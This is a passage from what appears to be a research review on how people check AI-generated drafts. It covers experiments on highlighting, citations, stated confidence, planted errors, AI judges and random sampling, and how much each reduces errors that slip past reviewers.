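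Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Qazi and colleagues report that the physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If that is an average over all six cases, and the cues made no difference when the advice was sound, they raised scores on the flawed cases by about 15 points. In the group's first trial, flawed advice lowered the average score by 14 points, so the 7.6-point gain may have offset about half of that loss. But the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the true gain could be much smaller than 7.6 points.

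Both groups worked in sessions of about 75 minutes, and the registered outcomes concern the quality of the diagnoses rather than speed. The result therefore doesn't show how many minutes the cues add or save per case.

The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, because physicians got both or neither. The general reminder probably had less effect. Most of Skitka's students followed their monitor even though they believed it failed almost one time in five. A light is more useful because it singles out a particular recommendation.

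However, a physician who sees a red light and discards the advice may not have checked it. She may have moved her trust from ChatGPT to the three models that rated its advice. Researchers could test this by putting red lights on some sound recommendations and green lights on some flawed ones. If physicians then discarded the sound advice and accepted the flawed advice, they would be following the light instead of examining the case.

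That would still reduce errors as long as the lights were usually right, which was fairly easy to achieve in the trial because the researchers planted the errors. In a clinic, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes and might miss them for the same reasons it made them.

### Highlighted errors at Accenture

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that the participants were 140 of Accenture's research staff. Each had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received ChatGPT drafts, could use as much or as little of them as they liked, and could consult any source.

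One group saw plain drafts. A second saw drafts with likely false statements highlighted in orange and, below each draft, a list in blue of facts from the prompt that were missing from the text. A third saw the same marks plus purple highlights on text that matched the prompt and trusted sources. Accenture had no finished tool that could produce these highlights reliably, so the researchers made them partly with software and partly by hand.

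People with highlighted drafts missed about 24 percent fewer errors in the first summary and 9 percent fewer in the second than people with plain drafts, so they still missed most of the errors that people missed without highlights.

The effect on omissions was much larger. People with plain drafts caught 17 percent of them, compared with 54 percent in the second group and 48 percent in the third. Even when the tool listed the missing facts under the draft, people failed to restore about half of them. Some may have decided that a fact didn't belong in a short summary.

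The third group took 43 percent longer than the control group on the first summary and 61 percent longer on the second. The second group's time did not differ significantly from the control group's, so the researchers recommend its version. But with fewer than 50 people in each group and 70 hours to spread the work over, a moderate slowdown could easily have gone unnoticed. The purple highlights seem to have been a bad idea, since they made the work much slower and people did not catch more omissions with them.

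The researchers call the highlights "friction" and argue that they worked by making people slow down and think. A simpler explanation is that an orange highlight shows people where to look. In Lijo's model, this would cut the time needed to find an error, which improves the result even if the checker is no more careful. The researchers also included some errors without highlights. If people who saw highlights had caught more of these too, that would suggest they read the whole draft more carefully, but the article doesn't count these errors separately.

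By a software measure of similarity, 60 to 80 percent of the text in participants' final summaries was identical to ChatGPT's drafts. After the experiment, all three groups gave about the same answer when asked whether they were now more aware of the types of errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Gosline takes this as a sign of overconfidence and advises firms to build safeguards into their tools instead of relying on individuals to be careful. The answers could also mean that the highlights helped with the draft at hand without teaching anyone what to look for in the next one, in which case the benefit would end once the highlights were removed. Accenture developed the tool and sells advice on AI, so an independent repetition would be useful.

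### Explanations and citations

Most AI systems already explain their answers and often cite sources, which could help a checker. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of explanations and sources on 308 paid online volunteers. The volunteers answered difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question they saw a right or wrong AI answer, either alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

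| What the volunteers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Time per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67% | 78% | 53 seconds |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 63 seconds |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 83 seconds |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 86 seconds |

Volunteers accepted so many wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. The differences between the rows are more informative. An explanation made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but they spent about half a minute longer on each wrong answer. When people saw both, they accepted nearly as many wrong answers as when they saw neither, although they took much longer.

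Of the 308 volunteers, 189 didn't open a single link to a source. When the AI's answer was wrong, 37 percent of people who opened at least one link gave the right answer, compared with 24 percent of those who were offered links and opened none. Most people who opened a link still answered wrongly, even though the links led to real pages that were mostly accurate. The volunteers were amateurs who spent about two minutes on each question, so a lawyer who opens a cited case should do better. But the result suggests that opening a source shouldn't by itself count as checking the answer.

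Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil put the country's share of the continent's population at more than two thirds, but also gave figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make it about half. People accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83 percent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions therefore helped some readers, but most either missed or ignored them.

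People use evidence better when it takes little effort to check. According to a summary of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase overreliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking an output is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two online experiments that fit this, in which citations opened a small window showing the steps and results of the analysis behind a claim about data. Volunteers tended to rate correct claims as more accurate when they had these citations than when they had no explanation. Volunteers with the citations also rated incorrect claims as less accurate than volunteers who saw the computer code or no explanation did. These ratings are opinions, and the volunteers didn't have to correct anything. For the associate, the equivalent would be a citation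 that opens the court opinion at the relevant passage, next to the sentence she is checking.

#### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Showing readers the source passage isn't enough if they misjudge it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians who work in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited. They had to judge whether each passage supported the AI's answer before they could change or confirm their own. The procedure's estimated length was 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question.

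Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table shows how often they ended up with the right answer when they and the AI initially disagreed.

| Who was right at first | Physician saw support in a citation | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
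| Only the physician | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians saw that no passage supported a wrong AI answer, they almost always kept their own correct answer. When they thought a passage did support the AI's answer, they gave up their correct one in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues point out that no source can truly have supported an incorrect answer, so the check failed in these cases. They suspect that physicians mistook passages about the right disease or drug for proof of the AI's specific claim.

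The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers would appear supported. Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the passages, in which case being persuaded partly caused their judgment of the citation rather than resulting from it. The experiment also had no group that saw the same answers without citations.

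Other studies do suggest that the mere presence of evidence can persuade people. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), volunteers received answers to their own questions with no citation, one or five. For some volunteers, the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions. Chanda and colleagues report that citations increased trust even when they were random. They also cite a study in which heatmaps marking the relevant part of an image made radiologists quicker to defer to the AI, whether its diagnosis was right or wrong.

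### Stated uncertainty and polished prose

An AI system can also state how sure it is, to encourage people to check doubtful claims more closely. Experiments on this with online volunteers have had disappointing results.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 volunteers eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. All had a university degree, and none worked in medicine. One group saw no information about the model's uncertainty. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on each word that was darker where uncertainty was higher. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

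None of the three displays made people more accurate. The groups got between 62 and 66 percent of the questions right and took about the same time, with no significant differences between them. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI somewhat more often than people who saw no uncertainty display (73 percent compared with 67 percent). Those who saw a score for each step checked less and seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. They opened links for an estimated 32 percent of answers, compared with 56 percent in the group without scores, and also searched the web less.

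One likely reason for the lack of benefit is that language models are often confident when they are wrong. A confidence cue can only direct people's attention to errors if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The researchers didn't select answers with good uncertainty scores, because they wanted to test what users get in practice. In the Accenture experiment, by contrast, people had helped to place the highlights, and in the trial by Qazi and colleagues the lights came from models judging errors that someone else had planted.

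People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or as a measure of how closely it followed its source. One assumed that a highly confident system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. In an experiment with 5,151 people, labels for confidence and sources had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed. The effects disappeared when people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured impressions, so it can't show whether the labels help people catch errors.

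Wording may matter as well. In an earlier experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues cite, people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but". An impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. Warren and colleagues mention another study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. At a law firm, an associate who doubts a good citation loses time if she looks it up again and damages the brief if she deletes it.

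Fluent prose might discourage checking. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it found tested this directly. A simple test would put the same errors into a polished draft and a clumsy one.

### Forced pauses

A more forceful approach is to stop people from accepting an answer straight away. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing functions, on online participants. One example is requiring people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

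That trade-off is a problem in an office, where people can find ways around a tool they dislike. *Who Does What?* (2026) also notes that forcing functions made automation bias worse in some studies, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A physician who has to dismiss a warning on every message will probably stop reading the warnings.

A pause also uses up checking time. If software made the associate wait one minute before approving each of the 60 citations, she would lose an hour that she could have spent on lookups. A pause is worth the time only if people think during it, and Chanda's physicians show that even a compulsory look at the evidence can go wrong.

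### Accountability for accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a different incentive in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), again with a computer that monitored a simulated flight. Some participants expected to have to justify their performance afterwards. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the computer had failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

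More accountability may not help lawyers or doctors as much, since they already answer for their work. But they usually answer for an error only when someone else discovers it, perhaps months later. If an associate misses a misdescribed case and nobody ever looks it up, she will hear nothing about it. What her firm holds her to account for also matters. If partners can see how quickly she finishes a brief but not how many errors she missed, she has a reason to check less. A second checker can also weaken accountability, as the early-career nurses seem to show.

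### Planted errors as routine practice

Planted errors can give checkers prompt feedback. At many airports, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells the screener soon afterwards whether she noticed them. This practice, called threat image projection, measures the detection rate and also makes targets more common. Their frequency matters because real weapons are very rare, and the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear.

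The model of the suspicious associate gives an idea of how much planting errors could help. When 1 percent of citations are false, her best threshold lets her catch 58 percent of the false ones. Suppose her firm replaces two or three correct citations in each brief with false ones, raising the share of false citations to about 5 percent. If she can't tell planted errors from real ones, and the firm treats missing either kind as equally serious, her best threshold falls from 1.80 to 0.97. She then catches 85 percent of both the planted and the real errors, but she also queries about ten correct citations per brief instead of two.

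This calculation assumes that she adjusts fully to the new error rate, which real checkers may not do. Like the original model, it fits judgments better than database searches. But even if she already looks up every citation, planted errors could make her read the opinions more closely.

Planted errors need to resemble the ones that the AI system makes. If a firm plants only invented cases, its associates will get practice in finding those and feedback that makes them feel competent, but they will keep approving real cases that the brief misdescribes. The firm could instead reuse errors that its lawyers caught in earlier AI drafts, but these wouldn't include any that everyone missed. Some planted errors should therefore come from outside the firm, such as those that judges or opposing lawyers found in other firms' briefs.

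## Choosing which items to check: confidence scores and second AI checkers

Planted errors can make people check more carefully, but they don't help with items that nobody opens. A partial check can catch nearly as many errors as a full one only if the selected items contain most of them.

Suppose an output has 100 items, ten of them wrong, and a checker has time for 30 and catches 90 percent of the errors in the items she checks. If she picks 30 at random, they will contain three errors on average, and she will remove 2.7. If she can pick 30 that contain eight errors, she will remove 7.2 on average. An equally careful check of all 100 would remove nine on average, so the targeted check removes 80 percent as many errors for 30 percent of the work.

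Targeting can also backfire. If she picks the 30 items that look most doubtful, but most of the errors look fine, she may find fewer errors than she would in 30 random items. The risk score in the Swedish mammography trial worked because it was higher for women with cancer. For most AI drafts, the nearest equivalent is the model's stated confidence.

### How much checking stated confidence can save

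*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured this on six document tasks from regulated finance. The models had to extract terms from fund documents, screen names against a list, reconcile balances with transaction logs, classify clients under European rules, summarize filings, and compare the terms of several funds. For the first four tasks, a script chose the correct values and then generated documents from them, so the right answers were known in advance. The last two used real filings.

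Four models did three versions of every task, running each version three times. The first version only asked for the task. The second also told the model to cite a source passage and state its confidence for each element, and to decline if the document didn't support an answer. The third added a pass in which the model checked its output against the source and corrected it. This made 72 combinations of task, model and version, with 5,093 scored elements in total.

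Ahuja then calculated how much of the output a reviewer would have to check, starting with the lowest-confidence elements, to leave no more than 1 percent of elements wrong.

| Version | Elements correct | Share to review | Tolerance held | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| The same, plus self-verification | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

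The plain version needed a full review because it gave the reviewer nothing to sort by, but this is partly a result of the setup, which let the reviewer sort only by stated confidence. The models got every extracted fund term right but about a fifth of the reconciliation elements wrong. A firm that had measured error rates by task could concentrate on reconciliations even if its tool stated no confidence.

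Citations and confidence statements roughly halved the amount of output a reviewer had to check to get the error rate below 1 percent. On average, about 5 percent of the elements in this version were wrong, so the reviewer had to catch about four fifths of the errors. The less confident half of the output must therefore have contained roughly that share, much more than a randomly selected half would.

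However, no human review took place, and the calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the elements she inspects. If she caught 90 percent of those errors, reviewing 49 percent of the elements would leave about 1.4 percent of all elements wrong. If she caught only 33 percent, even reviewing every element would leave 3.5 percent wrong.

Self-verification took more than twice as long as the plain version, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Ahuja calls it the only version that failed to hold the tolerance, but by the paper's counts the plain version also failed in some configurations. Self-verification held the tolerance in 16 of 20 configurations and the plain version in 17, a difference much too small to rank them.

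#### Why thresholds chosen with hindsight mislead

A confidence threshold based on one batch may miss errors in the next. Suppose a firm checks all 100 items in a pilot, finds that every error had a stated confidence of 85 or less, and decides that its staff can safely skip everything above 85. If an error in the next batch has a score of 93, the staff won't check it.

To avoid this, Ahuja set each threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. With thresholds chosen in hindsight, reviewers would have needed to inspect 37.5 percent of the plain output instead of 100 percent, and 40 percent of the output with confidence statements instead of 49 percent. For the self-verified version, the hindsight figure was 47 percent, higher than the 44 percent in the table. A threshold chosen in hindsight should give the minimum, so the 44 percent probably reflects thresholds that let reviewers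 stop too early.

Small pilots can also mislead. In 57 of the 72 combinations, the model got everything right in a single run on one case, but only 32 combinations met a stricter standard that included 99 percent accuracy across all cases and repeats.

#### Summaries

Stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors in summaries. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect element, the incorrect one had the lower confidence score 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A reviewer who checked the least confident 30 percent of elements would therefore catch little more than 30 percent of the errors.

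Ahuja counted a claim in a summary as correct if the cited passage appeared in the filing. A claim that misdescribed a real passage therefore passed, so the result does not measure how well confidence scores reveal such errors.

### Errors the model is sure of

When a model repeats the same wrong answer every time, a reviewer who uses its confidence to choose what to check can miss the error. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) gave three small open models about 6,100 questions on figures in company filings and compared each answer with eight further attempts at the same question. Depending on the model, 5 to 19 percent of all answers were wrong even though all eight further attempts agreed with them. Among the unanimous answers, 15 to 23 percent were wrong.

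Wang then compared ways to choose 20 percent of the answers for review. One was to ask the model whether its answer was true. Another was to use a probe, a simple statistical classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The table gives the share of errors in the selected answers and the share expected from random selection.

| Selection method | All errors, Qwen3-8B | Unanimous errors, Qwen3-8B | Unanimous errors, Llama-3.1-8B |
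|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model's own verdict | 37% | 23% | 7% |
| Probe | 45% | 40% | 26% |

The models' own verdicts flagged many of the errors on which their answers varied. For unanimous errors, where all the answers agreed, Qwen's verdicts were hardly better than chance and Llama's were much worse. A reviewer who relied on Llama's verdicts would have missed 93 percent of its unanimous errors.

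The probe did better, but most firms can't use one because it needs access to the model's internals. It also has to be trained for each kind of task. When Wang trained it on one set of financial questions and tested it on another, it usually did worse than the simpler signals. The models were far smaller than those behind commercial products, so these percentages may not apply to the tools that lawyers and analysts use.

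### Scores based on past corrections

A firm can record how often people have corrected the model on similar items, instead of asking the model how sure it is. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) simulated this at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*. Clinicians had already reviewed the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decided whether each change of treatment began a new line of therapy. When GPT-5-mini was given the same decisions to make, it got at least one wrong for roughly three patients in ten.

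The researchers calculated how many patients clinicians would have to review before no more than 5 percent of the whole group still had an error.

| Order of review | Patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 82% |
| Lowest model confidence first | 62% |
| Least supported by past corrections first | 45% |
| Patients with errors first (perfect knowledge) | 30% |

The model's confidence was of limited use because it rated 96 percent of its decisions at 8 or more out of 10. The better score estimates the chance that a decision is wrong as

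(e + 4π)/(n + 4),

where n is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have reviewed, e is the number they overturned, and π is a starting guess based on how consistently they decide such cases. If π is 0.3, the estimate begins at 30 percent. If clinicians then review 20 similar decisions and overturn one, it falls to 9 percent.

This worked because the errors were concentrated in a few kinds of decision. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63 percent of decisions but only 5 percent of errors. Decisions involving a transplant made up 9 percent of the total but 34 percent of errors. A law firm might find a similar pattern if it logged the type of citation and area of law each time someone corrected an AI draft.

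The 45 percent is again a hindsight figure, since only someone with the answers could know when the errors had fallen to 5 percent. The method also estimates the remaining errors. Reviewers who waited for that estimate to reach 5 percent would have stopped after 56 percent of patients, when the errors had actually fallen to 2.1 percent. They would have checked more patients than necessary, but would not have stopped too early in any of the 100 simulated groups. The simulation assumes that the clinicians were always right, and all the groups came from the same 136 patients.

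### Weighing the harm

A less likely error can be more important to look for if it would do more damage. Suppose an associate is checking a brief that depends on one well-known case. There is a 2 percent chance that the citation is false, and an error would create 40 hours of extra work. An obscure background citation has a 10 percent chance of being false, but an error there would create only one hour of extra work. If each citation takes six minutes to check and the check always works, checking the first avoids an average of 48 minutes of extra work and checking the second avoids six. The associate should therefore check the well-known case first.

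In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared ranking answers for review by risk alone with ranking them by risk, harm and ease of repair. They built a benchmark of 720 answers, half of them wrong, and used each ranking to choose 20 percent for review. Almost all the answers chosen were wrong under both rankings, but the fuller ranking found about 102 errors that someone could fix mechanically from the evidence, compared with about 43 for risk alone.

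The fuller ranking tended to leave more serious errors unreviewed. In one run that the researchers broke down by type of error, the ranking skipped all 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding. The benchmark also gave no credit for finding an error that nobody could repair mechanically. A lawyer who can't repair a claim can still delete it, so the fuller ranking's advantage would be smaller for her.

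### A second AI system as checker

A firm can also have another AI system read the draft and flag likely errors. This is cheap enough to do for every item, but it helps only if the second system can detect the kinds of errors the draft contains.

To test AI judges of clinical notes, Fox and colleagues planted one error in each of 500 notes. They removed a fact established by the transcript from 298 notes and added or altered something in the other 202. Eight versions of an AI judge read the transcript and the note. The judges scored the flawed note below the correct version in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and random guessing would give 50 percent.

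In a clinic, a checker has no correct version of the note to compare with. When given single notes, none of the eight AI judges flagged those with omissions reliably more often than complete ones. Rewording the prompt, repeating the votes and optimizing the prompt automatically didn't solve the problem.

#### Checking fact by fact

Detection improved when the researchers turned the open question "Is anything missing?" into a list of specific ones. In one method, an AI system lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checks whether each fact is in the note and flags the note if a critical one is absent. This caught 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of complete notes. Another method did the listing and checking in a single prompt and allowed more reasoning. It caught 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged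 6.2 percent of complete notes.

The single prompt was also cheaper, at about 5 cents a note, but it returned only a score. The longer method named the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, so a clinician could check it at once. Both methods usually failed if the note mentioned the fact again elsewhere.

In the researchers' census of AI scribes, 15.4 percent of notes had omissions. If the single prompt did as well in a clinic with that rate, then out of 1,000 notes it would flag about 57 of the 154 with omissions and 52 of the complete ones. Clinicians who reviewed only the flagged notes would read 11 percent of all notes and see 37 percent of those with omissions, a useful gain over random selection. But about 11 percent of the unflagged notes would still have an omission, so the lack of a flag would be only weak evidence that a note is complete.

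Real notes may be harder to check. When the researchers tried the methods on notes from commercial scribes, the thresholds from the benchmark no longer worked and they had to set new ones. Fox works for Composo, a company that uses an AI judge in its own evaluations. That judge was among those that did little better than chance on omissions.

#### Planted errors in psychology papers

Omissions were also the hardest errors to catch in a test of AI peer review. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and all seven errors they missed were omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and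 exclusions, and no system flagged that it was missing.

Different systems caught errors that others missed, whereas running the same model three times found no additional errors. But the systems often missed the same errors, and some errors were hard for all of them. If their misses had been independent, the eleven systems in the results would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors between them.

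Pooling also produces many comments to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, to catch 71 errors, and the eleven systems together made 3,641, including duplicates. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how many of the other comments were correct. Some probably were, because the original papers had flaws of their own. An AI model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions. The 93 percent figure measures how many planted errors the systems can point to, not whether a person with limited time would find them among the comments.

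#### Why a judge's accuracy can mislead

An AI judge that approves almost everything looks accurate if most of the answers are right. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had AI models judge one another's answers to exam questions. GPT-5.5 answered about 81 percent correctly, so a judge that approved all its answers would have been right equally often. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84 percent of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers. Firms should therefore ask vendors what share of wrong answers a judge catches and how often it flags right ones.

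The researchers also calculated whether an AI judge would reduce the human work needed to estimate a model's accuracy. People have to check some answers to measure how often the judge errs, and they could instead check a random sample of the model's answers. The judge saved human work in only 6 of 56 pairs of models on text questions and in none on questions with images, even under idealized assumptions.

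### Flags followed by ordinary review

An ordinary search may still find errors that an AI system can't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated combining the two methods for SNAP, the US food assistance program. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. The simulation did not test an actual AI tool. It used errors that auditors had found in real cases to estimate how many staff could have corrected by reviewing cases before payment.

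| Procedure | Jurisdictions below 6%, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Search cases in order of estimated risk | 25 |
| Check only the discrepancies that AI flags | 19 |
| Check AI flags, then search unflagged cases in order of risk | 26 |

In Massachusetts, checking every case the AI flagged did not bring the error rate down to the target, because some errors can't be detected from the file. A system can detect that a caseworker entered the wrong wage from a pay stub, but it can't detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

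Where both the risk-ordered search and the combined procedure reached the target, the search typically took about seven times as much reviewer time. Much of the combined procedure's advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80 percent of flags point to real errors, and that reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80 percent of the real errors. Each flag check therefore has a 64 percent chance of correcting an error. An ordinary check of one part of a case was assumed to take ten minutes and to succeed half the time when that part contains an error. When the assumed success rate of ordinary checks was raised to 80 percent, the ratio of reviewer time fell to 2.8.

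The combined procedure still cost less than the search in most jurisdictions under every set of assumptions in the study. Flags alone gave much less stable results, bringing between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below 6 percent, depending on which errors the AI system could detect.

The combined procedure missed the target only in Washington, D.C. After reviewers dealt with the flags in a case, they didn't search the rest of it, so any unflagged errors there remained. In a variant where reviewers also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions reached the target, though usually at a higher cost. A lawyer makes the same mistake as the reviewers who skipped those parts if she corrects the one citation her software flagged and then treats the whole brief as checked.

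### When AI systems agree on an error

Another way to target checks is to give several AI systems the same question and have a person check the cases where the systems disagree. This works badly if the systems tend to make the same mistakes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) examined this problem in a mathematical simulation with no real AI systems.

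Nine simulated systems vote on a yes-or-no question. Normally each is wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. In one case in ten they share a failure, such as a misleading source, and each is then wrong 80 or 90 percent of the time. A checker who is wrong 2 percent of the time reviews about a quarter of the cases. The table shows the share of final answers that are wrong under different ways of choosing which cases to review.

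| Cases the checker reviews | Systems wrong 80% of the time in a shared failure | Systems wrong 90% of the time in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Close votes (5–4 or 6–3) | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Random cases | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Cases with the largest expected benefit | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Checking close votes works better than random checks in the milder scenario but worse in the more severe one, where 24 percent of unanimous votes are wrong. Nine systems that are each right 80 percent of the time all agree on the right answer in only 13 percent of ordinary cases (0.8⁹). When a shared failure makes each system wrong 90 percent of the time, they all agree on the wrong answer in 39 percent of cases (0.9⁹). In the severe scenario, the best policy is to check unanimous votes first.

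Something similar happened in Ahuja's study, where one answer key put a client in the wrong regulatory category. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake. All the automated checks passed, and Ahuja found the error only after noticing that the result looked implausible.

### Random checks of unflagged items

A firm can't tell from the votes alone whether it is in the mild scenario or the severe one. It has to check some unanimous answers and see how many are wrong. If it uses confidence scores or AI flags, it also has to check some unflagged items, because otherwise it won't learn which errors those methods miss.

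For example, suppose an AI checker flags 200 of a firm's 1,000 citations, and associates find that 40 of these are false. To estimate how many of the other 800 are false, they check a random 100 and find three false ones, which suggests about 24 in the 800. The flagged citations, 20 percent of the total, then included 40 of roughly 64 false ones, or 62 percent. The estimate is rough, since the 800 could plausibly have contained anywhere from 5 to 68 false citations, but it improves as the firm adds results from later briefs.

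Checking the random sample removes only three errors, so checking flagged items is a better use of time for cleaning up this batch. But the firm can use the sample to judge whether it can keep relying on the flags or should check far more of the unflagged items.

Choi and colleagues tested a refined version in a simulation using exam questions with known answers. They grouped a model's answers by stated confidence, drew a random sample from each group, and weighted each group's result by its number of answers. This works even if the model is badly overconfident, because the scores are used only to group the answers. With 200 checked answers, the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points when each group's sample was proportional to its size. With equal samples from every group, it was typically off by about 4.6 points, because a few groups held most of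 the answers. If most of an AI system's answers have high confidence scores, most of the random checks should be of those answers.

The random checks also have to continue after the flags have proved reliable. When a score is based on past corrections, reviewers gradually stop checking the kinds of items that the model usually gets right. If an update then makes the model worse at one of those kinds, nobody will notice unless reviewers still check some items of that kind.

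Random checks of individual items miss omissions, just as a full re-check does. To estimate how often its AI drafts leave out an important decision, a firm would have to pick a few whole briefs at random and have someone redo the research.

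## Surveys and work records: how much checking is done and what it costs

Surveys and work records give some idea of how much checking organizations do, but they don't measure how many errors got through. Surveys collect what people say about their checking, while logs record what they opened, edited or approved.

### What people report

McKinsey's *The state of AI* reports a July 2024 survey of 1,491 people in 101 countries. Among those whose organizations used generative AI, 27 percent said employees review all AI-generated content before use, for instance before a customer sees a chatbot's answer. A similar share said employees check 20 percent of it or less. People in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say employees review everything.

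These answers give only a rough idea of how much content is reviewed, since even the partner's read-through of the hypothetical brief would have counted as a review. The content also included marketing images, which often have no source to check against, so a low share of reviewed content isn't always alarming.

Respondents may also describe the policy instead of the practice. In the Sydney hospital study, nurses carried out only about 1 percent of the independent double-checks that policy required. A manager there could have reported in a survey, in good faith, that nurses double-check every dangerous medicine. Managers may also not know which work involves AI. Accounting Today's *Humans* mentions a survey by the accounting firm EisnerAmper in which a significant share of professionals didn't tell their supervisors that they use AI.

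McKinsey's newer survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,719 people in May and June 2026. It included a question on whether the organization had determined how and when a person needs to validate a model's output. Organizations that earned the most from AI were more likely to have done so. But such a rule could allow spot-checks or require full re-checks, so the answers can't show whether people check a larger share of outputs than in 2024.

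Individuals seem to check even less than organizations claim to. Accounting Today also cites a study by the trend analytics company Exploding Topics, which found that only 8 percent of people regularly verify information from AI. But most people who read an AI summary of a web search have much less at stake than a lawyer with a brief. In the same article, the accounting professor David Wood guesses that 95 percent of the AI errors he has seen came from users who copied a small hallucination without reviewing the output. His guess covers only errors that came to light.

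### Edits to AI-drafted messages

Hospital record systems log whether a clinician starts a reply to a patient from the AI's draft or from a blank page, and how much of the draft the clinician changes. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, examined 23 studies, most of which used simulated messages. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts. They used 12 percent in one pilot, 20 percent in another, and 17.5 percent in a third, which rose to 35.8 percent in a follow-up that included nurses. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, also report low use in live pilots and say that drafts almost always needed editing before they were sent.

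In the third pilot, clinicians used 2.6 percent of drafts with minimal edits or none. In Biro's simulation, 35 to 45 percent of physicians sent the erroneous drafts unedited. The lower figure may not mean that the pilot's clinicians were far more careful, because the two figures probably have different denominators. If the 2.6 percent refers to all drafts, including those that clinicians ignored, then roughly 7 to 15 percent of the drafts they used went out almost unchanged. Clinicians in a live system can also skip drafts that look poor, so the ones they start from are better than average.

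Edits often have nothing to do with errors, so a high edit rate is weak evidence that reviewers are catching them. Suppose two clinics each receive 100 drafts, 20 of which contain one error.

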